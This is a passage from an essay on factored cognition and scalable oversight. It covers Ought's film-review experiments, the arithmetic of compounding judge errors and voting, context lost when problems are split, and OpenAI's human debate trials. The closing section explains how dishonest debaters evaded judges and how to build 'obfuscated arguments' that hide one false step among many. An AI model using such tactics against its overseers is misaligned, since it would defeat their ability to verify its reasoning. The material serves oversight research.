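The isolation was incomplete because there were too few participants to give everyone a separate tree, so many of them judged several steps of the same one. A judge who had already seen two subclaims about Chinese politics would bring that knowledge to the next step. Ought called this information contamination. It avoided such assignments where it could, asked participants whether they had been affected, and excluded their judgments if they said yes, but this check could miss effects that participants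 didn't notice.

Finally, Ought hadn't preregistered the experiment, meaning it hadn't committed to its analysis before collecting the data. It had a threshold in mind from earlier work but dropped it because the new setup was too different. The instructions to judges also changed slightly during the experiment, although Ought didn't think this affected the results. Ought took the large disagreement between judges as a sign that the task wasn't clear enough, and suggested starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. If that is right, unclear instructions may have made the method look less capable than it is, so not all of the experiment's flaws bias the results in the method's favor.

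Ought published all the trees and judgments, with the judges' written explanations. Someone could therefore reduce one of these problems without new participants, by choosing the settings on half of the trees and testing them on the other half. This would give a less biased estimate of accuracy, though an even less precise one.

### The larger trees that Ought didn't build

Ought had already ended its factored evaluation experiments when the results appeared. In a post about its new forecasting tool, Ought (2020) wrote that it had wrapped them up at the end of 2019. None of the remedies in the table was tested in a further experiment of this kind. When Evans (2020) shared the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, a reader named Wei Dai called them not very conclusive and asked what had happened to the promised follow-ups, but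 nobody replied. In a later question-and-answer session, someone asked whether anyone was still researching factored cognition. A member of Ought's staff answered, "Outside of Elicit, not sure", and then named a few researchers who were interested.

Larger trees are the most important remedy left untested. Ought wanted simpler steps for the eight false positives with complex steps and deeper trees for the six false negatives with indirect evidence, which together make up 14 of the 21 errors. It hoped that a depth-5 tree would eventually settle claims that a depth-2 tree couldn't, and that the method would work for entire collections of books. But its only comparison, between depths 1 and 2, gives no clear sign that more depth helps. A deeper tree also contains more steps that somebody can misjudge, so each step has to be enough easier to judge to offset the added chances for error.

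## How judging errors combine across steps

Under the weakest-link rule, judges have to accept every step of the argument for a true claim, so each added step is another chance to reject it by mistake. Suppose judges accept a valid step with probability *q*, and their verdict on one step has no bearing on their verdict on the next. A true claim whose argument has *n* steps then survives with probability

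recall = qⁿ.

In the film-review experiment, Ought accepted 42% of the true claims at depth 2, where trees averaged 4.2 steps. Solving q^4.2 = 0.42 gives an acceptance rate *q* of about 0.81 per valid step. Wrongly rejecting about 19% of valid steps is therefore enough to lose 58% of the true claims.

The way judging errors combine across steps is a serious problem for the depth-5 trees that Ought hoped for. If every claim rests on three subclaims, such a tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 steps.

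| Depth | Steps | Recall if *q* is 0.81 | *q* needed for 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 81% | 0.900 |
| 2 | 4 | 43% | 0.974 |
| 3 | 13 | 6% | 0.992 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.02% | 0.997 |
| 5 | 121 | About one claim in a hundred billion | 0.999 |

The third column is too pessimistic, because deeper trees are meant to make each step easier. But just to keep recall at 42%, the steps would have to become so much easier that judges rejected only 0.7% of valid ones, down from 19%.

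If the argument for a false claim has one flawed step, which judges accept with probability *b*, they accept the claim with probability b × q^(n−1). Ought accepted one of 25 false claims at depth 2, which puts *b* at roughly 0.08. Judges are q/b times as likely to accept a true claim as a false one for any number of steps, so in this model a longer argument lowers recall but doesn't change precision. The model also implies that judges would have rejected about half of the false claims even if they had missed the flaw, because they would have wrongly rejected a valid step.

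### What the calculation leaves out

The value of 0.81 applies to a group of judges under a particular rule for combining their estimates. At depth 1, where a tree has a single step, the same calculation gives a *q* of 0.36. Ought had tuned the rule separately for each depth and required a much higher estimate at depth 1, so the lower value doesn't show that those steps were harder.

The formula also attributes every lost claim to judging errors, including claims lost because the expert's argument contained a bad step. The judges' real *q* was therefore probably above 0.81.

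Whether steps are independent matters more. Some reviews are hard to judge throughout, and some experts consistently write badly, so rejections may cluster in the same trees. Suppose judges accept 99.9% of valid steps in 40% of the trees, and 45% of valid steps in the other trees. Recall at 4.2 steps would again be 42%, but at 121 steps it would still be 35%, because judges would still accept most of the easy trees. Ought's overall recall fits both this case and a uniform acceptance rate of 0.81 per step, but the two imply very different recall for deeper trees.

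### When more judges help

Ought had turned to ensembling to catch avoidable mistakes. Suppose that a single judge is right about a step 80% of the time and that judges err independently. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

The error rate has fallen by almost half. Larger groups reduce it further, but if a judge is right only 40% of the time, the same procedure increases it.

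| Judges | Majority is right if each judge is right 80% of the time | Majority is right if each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 31.7% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 26.7% |
| 23 | 99.94% | 16.4% |

In the first case, 23 judges per step are enough to bring recall in a 121-step tree above 90%, so the only obstacle is the amount of labour. One claim would take 2,783 judgments, slightly more than Ought collected in its entire experiment.

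In the second case, no amount of labour helps. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives a short proof of this for language models that answer the same question repeatedly, with each answer counted as a vote. As the number of votes grows, the chance that the right answer gets more votes than a given wrong one approaches 100% if the model is more likely to give the right answer than that wrong one, and zero if it is less likely to.

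Most groups of judges probably fall in between, with errors that are independent on most steps and shared on a few. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this with nine voters who occasionally face a shared failure, in which all of them become more likely to err. If this happens on one step in ten and raises each voter's error rate from 20% to 60%, a single voter is wrong 24% of the time and a majority of nine is wrong about 9% of the time. An unlimited number of voters would be wrong 10% of the time, because they would get every ordinary step right and every step with a shared failure wrong.

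Shared errors are common when models judge open questions. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had three models decide how bets on real events had turned out. Each model was right about 82% of the time, so a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time if their errors were independent. The actual majority vote was less accurate than that because the models' errors were correlated, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.69. Llama was also wrong in 77% of the cases where DeepSeek was wrong.

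### Which kind of error Ought had

Ought's judges made both random and systematic errors. Their wide disagreement about the same step looks like random error, but their average estimates mostly leaned towards believing the claim, even when it was false. This leaning is harmless on true claims, where averaging over more judges would bring the group closer to the right verdict, but it pulls the group towards the wrong verdict on false ones. Ought noted that it would have accepted more false claims if it had used the mean of the judgments.

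In Ought's error analysis, a step passed only if the 25th percentile of the judges' probabilities that it was valid exceeded 50%. A false claim could therefore pass only if roughly three-quarters of the judges found each of its steps more likely valid than not. With about seven judges per step, a few of these majorities may have occurred by chance, but a larger group from the same pool of judges would probably have accepted most of the false claims that passed.

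Choosing a low percentile avoids this problem by letting a few doubters overrule the majority. At Ought's best depth-2 setting, a single strong doubt (an estimate below 23%) was practically enough to reject a step. If 7.5 judges see each step and together accept 81% of the valid ones, each judge must strongly doubt a valid step about 2.8% of the time. If they accept 8% of the flawed ones (*b* = 0.08), each judge must strongly doubt a flawed step about 29% of the time. So a typical judge wouldn't strongly doubt a flawed step, but at least one in a group of seven or eight usually would.

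If a single veto can reject a step, adding judges does harm because each one might raise a false alarm. With 23 judges per step, the chance of accepting a valid step would fall from 81% to 52%. A better rule would require several judges to doubt a step. If 40 judges saw each step and six strong doubts were enough to reject it, then at the rates above the group would accept 99.9% of valid steps and only about 1% of flawed ones. Recall in a 121-step tree would be about 91%, but each claim would require 4,840 judgments. Adding judges can therefore correct some errors that most judges share, as long as a steady minority notices the flaw and rarely raises a false alarm.

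It is doubtful that Ought had such a minority. The 29% rests on a single accepted false claim and assumes that every flawed step attracts the same amount of doubt. In 16 of the 25 false trees, no step had a 25th percentile below 25%, so in most false trees strong doubters made up less than about a quarter of the judges on every step. Choosing a different percentile doesn't help if no judge notices the flaw. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves a related result for very large committees with correlated errors. Moving the acceptance threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and their weighted total never falls to zero.

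### A million steps without an error

Language models have since made it possible to test how long a task voting can keep free of mistakes when errors are mostly random. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move spoils it.

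Meyerson and his co-authors gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. Each call included the rules, the position of the disks, the previous move and a strategy. If the previous move was of the smallest disk, the model had to make the only legal move with another disk. Otherwise, it had to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. The model's move and the resulting position then went into the next call.

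Several calls answered each step, and the first answer to get three votes ahead of every other won. If a call is right with probability *p*, all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, and the required lead is *k*, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

About one in a thousand short responses was wrong, so making a single call per move would produce about a thousand mistakes over the puzzle's roughly one million moves. If calls are repeated until one answer leads by three votes, the chance of choosing a wrong answer is about one in a billion per move and 0.1% for the whole puzzle.

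The system solved the puzzle without an error. It needed at least three responses per step, or more than 3.1 million in total, but few steps needed many more than three. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost grows slightly faster than the number of steps.

The formula depends on errors being independent, so the researchers tested this by running the same 10,000 random steps twice. No step went wrong both times. To help keep errors independent, they also discarded any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such responses tended to contain errors that other calls repeated. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports the view that mistakes on this puzzle are mainly random. When models write out the moves in a single response, their growing failure rate fits an accumulation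 of small random errors better than a breakdown in reasoning.

One step still took 18 votes. In some calls, the model mistook the bottom disk of a peg for the top one and made an illegal move. It didn't update the position the same way each time, so the wrong votes were split among different answers, and the right answer eventually took the lead. Meyerson and colleagues found no apparent reason why this step was so much harder than the others.

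Splitting also makes voting more effective. If a call must make ten moves and gets each right 90% of the time, its whole answer is right only 35% of the time, and wrong answers can differ in many ways. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) found the same weakness in votes on whole problems. When at least half of a model's attempts at a hard problem agreed on an answer, that answer was right only 69% of the time. The paper's analysis suggests voting on problems that isolate a single basic step, where a wrong answer is unlikely to win a large majority.

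### A strategy supplied in advance

A million steps is far more than the 121 in a depth-5 tree, so a large number of steps isn't a barrier in itself. But the researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counts as a step, which is where Ought's players got stuck. They also knew the right answer to each step, which let them measure error rates in advance and choose the model and the number of votes accordingly. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the laboratory's own announcement, describes the system as executing a known plan and names creative reasoning as the next challenge.

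Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs steps small enough that a call is likely to find the right answer and no wrong answer is more likely. They leave open whether some important problems have no such decomposition, or have one that would take too much computation to find. Each step in the puzzle also has one exact answer, so software can count matching votes, whereas a question like "How likely is this subclaim, given these quotes?" has no answer that anyone can look up.

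In a smaller experiment, the model chose the splits itself. In some calls it proposed ways to divide a multiplication problem, in others it voted on the proposals, and the process repeated up to a fixed depth. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication it was tested on and about 95% of the six-digit ones. Choosing the splits goes beyond following a given plan, but the model has presumably seen many explanations of how to split a multiplication, whereas nobody has written comparable instructions for deciding whether a critic is glad about a film's politics.

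### When every vote repeats the mistake

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, again supplied the strategy and tried one move per call, but on a slightly less regular puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, red and blue pieces on a single row have to swap sides by sliding and jumping. With 12 pieces of each colour, the solution takes only 168 moves, yet OpenAI's o4-mini never completed it with one call per move, and voting raised its success rate to 16%.

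The model had no trouble with most moves, but it got a few wrong more than half the time. The mistake was usually the same: it chose a legal move, then left out a piece while copying a long row of identical red ones. Taking more votes only confirmed the mistake. The next call then started from the wrong board and had no record of the earlier one to correct it, much like the Relay players who inherited a faulty line of code.

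Pushkin and Abbé addressed this by giving each call a slightly larger view. When the votes on a move disagreed, they had the model predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before, then combined the predictions for the disputed move. A hard move was sometimes easier to get right from a position one or more moves earlier. The success rate with 12 pieces per colour rose to 56%, but a solution used about 5.6 million tokens, compared with 1.3 million for ordinary voting. The method also missed wrong moves when all the first votes agreed on them. This happened so often on the largest puzzles that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of first votes to 70.

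Isolated calls failed at the same steps however many of them voted, but different models found different steps hard, so the failures came largely from the model doing the work rather than from a fundamental limit. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the pieces so that the model can't lose count. If this works, the change in notation would fix a failure that more votes couldn't, but they haven't tested it.

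Planning tasks show the same pattern with less obvious mistakes. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), models planned a series of tool calls, and the most frequent plan was selected. With Qwen3.5-9B, a wrong plan was selected over a correct one on 25 tasks, and another run selected the same wrong plan on 24 of them. Many of the selected plans had the right form but used an unsuitable tool or missed a dependency between steps. Ought's judges made a similar mistake when they missed the gap in the argument about the Chinese film.

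### What more labour would have fixed

Random error probably explains much of Ought's low recall. Judges leaned towards belief, so when they rejected a valid step, it was often because one or two of them had an unusual doubt. Requiring several judges to doubt a step before rejecting it would prevent most of these rejections. Adding a second expert would also help with the experts' mistakes, since two experts are unlikely to make the same ones. The main exception is true claims with only indirect evidence, where most judges may share the same reasonable doubt.

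Large majorities of the judges approved the false claims that Ought accepted, so hiring more of the same judges would mostly have produced the same verdicts with greater confidence. Training might have helped judges spot flaws visible in the step itself, but not flaws apparent only from the rest of the review.

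## Context lost when a problem is split

Some of the false claims in the film-review experiment had honest support. The quote under the claim really did make it look true, and only the rest of the review showed that it wasn't. Ought described the pattern with two probabilities. If S is the false claim, q a short quote and t the full text of the review, then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

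Someone who reads only the quote should consider the claim more likely true than false, even though the whole review shows that it is almost certainly false. A judge who accepts the claim based on the quote hasn't made a mistake, so such quotes are the strongest candidate in Ought's data for a fundamental limit on decomposing problems.

In Ought's example, the tree about the adult activists, the false claim was that "the film features a group of high-school activists". The expert supported it with the quotes "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". The reviewer meant "kids" and "brats" as insults for immature people in their twenties. Several remarks elsewhere in the review indicate the activists' age, such as one that a member has graduated from college, but Ought found it hard to condense them into a short quote.

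A rebuttal could contain at most 200 characters, about 4% of a 5,000-character review. Ought notes that a 300-character quote would sometimes have been enough, so a slightly looser limit would solve those cases. Cases where the relevant remarks are scattered throughout the review are harder.

### What a single quote can undo

A probability of 0.6 means odds of 3 to 2 in favour of the claim, and a probability of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9. The rest of the review has to shift the odds by a factor of at least 1.5 ÷ (1/9) = 13.5 to get from one to the other.

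Suppose it does this through eight remarks, each of which lowers the odds of the claim by a factor of 1.4. Together they lower the odds by a factor of 1.4⁸, or about 14.8, and the probability of the claim falls to 9%. A rebuttal with room for only one of the remarks leaves it at 52%. If eight judges each saw the original quotes and a different remark, each would round 52% up to a yes, losing the evidence against the claim, and their unanimous vote would be wrong.

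A tree can avoid this loss if participants report how strong their evidence is and someone above them multiplies the results. So a tree can in principle handle evidence that merely adds up in small amounts from different parts of the review. But the tree has to be larger, and somebody has to think of asking about the characters' age, which is unlikely if nobody has read the whole review.

The paragraph about Ruth, the heroine who suffers one indignity after another, works in a similar way. The closest it comes to praise is a remark that one scene will "break the hearts" of people who read reviews, and even that describes an effect on a certain kind of viewer. Ought gives a second case, a review that spends two paragraphs describing the scenes that make a film avant-garde without ever using the word. A subclaim such as "The bar scene shows that the film is good" would fail every time, but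 an expert might still get this kind of evidence accepted in a tree by choosing more modest subclaims. "The reviewer describes the bar scene with sympathy" could pass on its own quote, and so could similar subclaims about other scenes. The judge of the top step would then have to notice that these subclaims together support the top claim.

Irony is worse, because the meaning of the whole can't be assembled from the meanings of the parts. Suppose a critic criticizes a film's wooden acting for two paragraphs and then writes, "What a triumph." A judge who sees only the last sentence will confidently report praise, and nobody further up the hierarchy will have a reason to doubt her. She could ask whether the critic is being ironic, but whoever answers must have read much of the rest of the review.

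Ought's proposed remedy, larger trees, is untested. It seems likely to work for the activists and perhaps for Ruth, where more room lets an expert say what she knows. It is much less certain to work for irony, or for any problem that no participant has seen in full.

### Why designers need overlapping knowledge

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, makes a more general argument from his experience on engineering teams. He grants that ten people can design a better and more complicated device than any one of them could alone, but says they do it by constantly explaining things to each other, until each understands much of what the others are doing. He thinks the project would collapse if a hundred people replaced the ten and each worked a tenth as long.

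Byrnes's reason is that abstractions leak. An abstraction is a simplified description of one part that lets other people use the part without knowing how it works. It leaks when a detail it leaves out turns out to matter somewhere else. He mentions a laser problem that is best solved by switching to a different algorithm, and a chip problem that goes away once somebody realises that users don't need quite what everyone assumed. A person whose subtask is "find a laser with less noise than this" can only answer that none exists, and the person who could change the algorithm may never hear why the noise mattered.

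Part of this problem is the amount of work involved. If any two parts of a design might affect each other, ten parts have 45 possible interactions and a hundred parts have 4,950. Someone could check each pair for conflicts in a separate workspace, which would be a lot of work, though each question would be small. The argument implies a fundamental barrier only if people can't recognise an interaction from short descriptions of the two parts, and Byrnes's examples don't show whether they can. The examples do suggest that the descriptions have to be good, and that somebody has to write them before knowing which details will matter.

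Crowdsourcing has a related problem. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) argue that its workflows constrain complex work. A workflow usually fixes the pieces before anyone starts, so a worker who discovers halfway through that the plan is wrong can't do much about it. The crowds that programmed an online shop did well with pieces prepared in advance, but their plan didn't need changing.

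Factored cognition is more flexible than a fixed workflow because participants write new subquestions as they go, but a participant can revise only the branch below her. If she finds that the question above her rests on a false assumption, she has to say so in her answer and hope that its reader understands. The same concern applies to language models. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023), which reviews 107 papers, lists adaptable structures among the strategies for getting creative output from a crowd or a chain of model calls.

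### Skills that take longer than a day to learn

The context people lack can include education. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which MIRI published in 2018 with Paul Christiano's replies. Christiano had described to him a system of people who each work for one day, pass each other's phone numbers around, and have no idea of the overall picture. The limit was one day because nobody could collect enough training examples if each one took a person a month.

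Yudkowsky asked how such a system could come up with Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the error changes without writing out the Hessian, the enormous table of second derivatives. He supposed that each agent arrives knowing arithmetic and is clever enough to learn algebra by evening. He chose the method because it has no everyday metaphor. Acceleration can give people some feeling for a second derivative, but he didn't believe that someone who hadn't really learnt calculus could be taught Hessian-free optimisation well enough to use it in a design.

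Yudkowsky saw one other way for the system to succeed. The agents could carry out the steps of a program that understands calculus without understanding it themselves, each acting as "an immortal dog that's been trained to operate a Turing machine". Elkins's lambda-calculus demonstration suggests that this is possible, but Yudkowsky thought it would defeat the purpose. He compared it to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who speaks only English follows written rules for answering messages in Chinese. The room as a whole may understand Chinese, but the man can't use it to order the food he likes. Similarly, well-meaning agents can't make sure that a system uses its mathematics for good ends if they don't understand the mathematics.

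Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming that a system of aligned parts must be aligned. He thought misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation. He wanted to start with weak agents that do none of this optimisation, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing it, and repeat the process. He agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. But he believed that people, "even humans who only have a short period of time", eventually reach good enough answers.

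Yudkowsky's main objection was to the short time each copy of Christiano would have. He accepted that a civilisation of long-lived copies could do good things, but he doubted that people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day would ever invent the wheel, however many of them there were. Christiano called this a disagreement about "the decomposability of cognitive work" and proposed to "actually run the experiment" on simple tasks where they expected different results.

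Ought's experiments don't settle whether splitting a problem works when participants must first learn a skill it requires. The judges of the film reviews already had every skill they needed, and so did most of the other participants. The relay experiment came closest to testing this because its problems need mathematical ideas, but nobody in it had to teach a newcomer calculus.

When language models replace people, each call starts with what the model learnt in training, including calculus, so the model can know a lot of mathematics while knowing very little about the task. Yudkowsky's objection then applies to concepts that aren't in any training data. Iterated amplification doesn't remove the difficulty for those concepts, because each round of training only teaches the model what a tree of calls could already work out in pieces.

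### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

When the workers are models, researchers can change what a worker sees without changing the worker. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) came close to isolating the effect of missing context in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four sets to a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3, now several generations old. A typical question is whether two bands, LostAlone and Guster, had the same number of members.

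In one condition, the model wrote out its reasoning step by step (a chain of thought). In a second, it wrote subquestions and answered them in a single context, where it could see the original question. In a third, as in factored cognition, a fresh copy of the model answered each subquestion without seeing the original question. The model then received the subanswers and chose a final answer.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also measured faithfulness, or how well the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. They cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the final answer changed. If it didn't, the model was probably ignoring what it had written. They also planted misleading hints in the prompt, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, and measured how much accuracy fell.

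| Condition | Accuracy | Sensitivity to cut reasoning | Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | Change in accuracy with misleading hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, no written reasoning | 79.7% | – | – | −10.5 points |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 10.8 | 9.6 | −11.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 11.7 | 28.7 | −16.0 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 20.5 | 33.6 | −3.6 points |

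Writing the reasoning as subquestions lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. Answering the subquestions in separate contexts lowered it by another 3.8 points, with drops of between 2 and 5 points on all four sets of questions. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points even on the set that includes the question about the bands, which splits neatly into two.

Some of this loss may have causes other than missing context. The separate-context version also planned its subquestions in a list instead of one at a time. While preparing the worked examples, Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the model sometimes worded subquestions so badly that nobody could have answered them on their own. A better writer of subquestions would have avoided some of those errors, so part of the 3.8-point loss is something like a participant limit.

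The last column shows the benefit of isolation. Misleading hints did much less damage in separate contexts than in one, because a copy that never sees a hint can't follow it. For oversight, this protection may justify losing a few points of accuracy. The isolation that keeps a judge from seeing the reviewer's irony would also keep her from seeing a manipulative remark.

### The same amount of thinking, alone or divided

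Systems of several model calls, or agents, often beat a single call simply because they do more computing. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, therefore gave both the same maximum number of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. They used two sets of questions that required the model to link several facts. In one set, every question required four.

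They expected the single agent to win because of a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M a message that somebody writes on the basis of C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. Someone who has the full text could always write the summary herself and then do whatever the reader of the summary would have done.

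The theorem explains why splitting can lose information, but it assumes readers who make perfect use of what they have. A real reader can't take in a whole library, so a good summary may help her more than the books, and factored cognition is meant for such cases.

Tran and Kiela compared the single agent with five arrangements that divide the thinking tokens among several agents. In two, a planner splits the question into parts, which workers answer either in sequence or in parallel. In the other three, the workers all get the whole question and take different roles, debate each other, or answer independently before a judge picks an answer. The table gives the average accuracy over four models and both sets of questions.

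| Arrangement | What each worker gets | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Whole question | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Parts in sequence | A part | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Parts in parallel | A part | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Different roles | Whole question | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | Whole question | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Independent answers | Whole question | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

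The first column matters little, because 100 tokens are too few for any useful reasoning. At 1,000 tokens, all five arrangements do worse than the single agent, by 3 to 8.5 points. That looks like overhead, since each worker has only a fraction of the budget. At 10,000 tokens, every worker has enough budget, and the arrangements where workers see the whole question nearly match the single agent. The two that split the question still trail it by 2.7 and 3.9 points. The larger budget doesn't close this gap, so the gap probably comes from the split itself.

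The pattern varies by model. With DeepSeek's model on the harder questions, even the best arrangement scored 5.7 points below the single agent, whether or not workers saw the whole question. When all the workers answer the same question, the group also gets several tries at it, which may hide other losses.

Tran and Kiela's error analysis gives some idea of how the loss happens. At 1,000 tokens on the harder questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 124 questions only as a single agent and on 72 only as a sequence of workers handling one part each. The sequence of workers considered about twice as many people, places and things, and tended to drift away from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases, the workers had written down the right answer but the one writing the final reply didn't recognise it as the answer, so a missing fact can't explain those errors.

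Splitting the work beat using a single agent in some of Tran and Kiela's tests on heavily damaged text. They tested a Qwen model at 1,000 tokens and replaced some of the words with random ones. The single agent did better when 30% of the tokens were replaced, but the sequence of workers did clearly better at 70%. The same reversal happened when they masked words. When they deleted words or added irrelevant sentences, the single agent kept its lead even at the highest levels of damage. So working in steps can help a model that has trouble separating good information from bad, but making the text longer wasn't enough to give splitting an advantage.

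### Which tasks gain from several agents

The effect of dividing the work varies far more between kinds of task than these few points suggest. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on six sets of tasks that require tools and many steps. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, which differ in whether the agents can talk to each other and whether one of them directs the rest. The table shows changes relative to the single agent's score.

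| Task | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on websites | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Everyday office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing bugs in software projects | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis gained the most because it divides naturally. One agent can read a company's filings, another can follow the news, and a third can look at the company's operations. A lead agent then combines their findings. A single agent went through the same sources one after another and didn't get far enough in any of them. But even the team whose members couldn't communicate did 57% better than the single agent, so much of the gain must have come from several agents searching at once.

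Performance fell most on planning tasks, and Kim and colleagues' records suggest that the cause was overhead. To craft a wall from blocks of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The team appointed one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up a recipe takes no time and everyone could see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary. No agent lacked information, but the team used up its limited budget on messages about a task too small to divide.

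Kim and colleagues also counted how often agents failed to use something that earlier steps had established. Single agents made this mistake at a rate of 15.8% to 25.2%, while teams with an agent in charge made it at a rate of 8.3%. If splitting a problem hurt mainly by hiding context, the teams should have done worse. An agent that collects everyone's findings evidently notices things that a single agent forgets halfway through a long task. Unlike Ought's judges, though, these agents could look things up in a shared environment, as coding agents can in a codebase.

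So the large losses come mostly from overhead, on tasks with a few steps in a fixed order. The loss that looks most like a result of missing context is smaller, around three or four points on questions about facts. None of these tests covers anything like the tone of a film review, where that loss could be larger.

The comparisons depend on what the researchers hold constant. Kim and colleagues meant to give single agents and teams equal budgets, but they report that teams with an agent in charge succeeded about as often overall as single agents, with less than a third as many successes per token. Those results are hard to reconcile with equal budgets. Tran and Kiela count only thinking tokens, which leaves out the input tokens used when several workers read the same material, as in Mosaic. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that input tokens account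 for most of the cost of such systems, so the choice of what to equalise determines whether single agents or teams do better.

Kim and colleagues' most robust result is that teams help less as the single agent gets better. The gains disappear once the single agent succeeds roughly 45% of the time, and above that a team tends to do worse than the agent alone. This could be a problem for iterated amplification, where extra copies have to keep helping even after many rounds of training have made the model strong. But the 45% refers to success on a particular set of tasks. A stronger model can move on to harder tasks, where it fails more often and could benefit from help again. Whether a team then helps depends on whether the harder tasks are more like financial analysis or more like planning.

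## Long arguments whose flaw cannot be found

A judge can approve a false conclusion even when the step in front of her is true and she has all the context she needs to check it. This can happen when the argument is so long that she sees only a small part of it, and her honest adviser can't tell her where to look for the flaw. Researchers at OpenAI encountered this problem while testing debate with human participants, around the time Ought ran its film-review experiment.

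### Physics debates at OpenAI

In the second half of 2019, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and their colleagues had people debate questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but a good grasp of the concepts. In one puzzle, the reader has to say what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one, before a judge who knew less physics than either of them. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

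*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that workers from the recruitment site Positly often judged carelessly. The team therefore accepted as judges only people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

In the early debates, which had few rules, dishonest debaters could avoid being caught by pretending not to understand a question, replying with a new one, or framing the problem misleadingly and then making true statements within that frame. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate couldn't reliably tell who was honest. The team then made both sides state separate claims. Each round dealt with one disputed claim from the round before, until the dispute was small enough for the judge to settle.

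Dishonest debaters could still exploit ambiguous words. In a puzzle about an iceberg with air trapped inside it, a debater could argue that "the iceberg" comes to displace more water, meaning only the ice. The debater could then conclude that the tub must overflow, which follows only if "the iceberg" includes the air. The team responded with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment of the ambiguous statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. When the debaters are people, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to that point can answer instead.

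These were faults in the rules, and better rules dealt with them. The next problem was different.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

In one trial, Barnes played both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was fairly sure that the dishonest argument was wrong, because it conflicted with an argument about perpetual motion, but she couldn't find the faulty step. Under the rules, an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw in it.

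In what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong and that a few of the many steps must be flawed, but neither knows which ones.

Such arguments are easy to build. Suppose Dana has to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that nobody in the debate knows much about, so it seems 50% likely to be true. She makes two claims, "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". Exactly one of them is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. She can defend each claim the same way with a fresh statement, which gives four claims, one of them false. After seven rounds she has 128 claims, each of which seems more than 99% likely to be true.

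In a real physics debate, a debater does this less formally, by picking a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right, about 50% likely if it is wrong, and similar to what an honest debater might say. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying.

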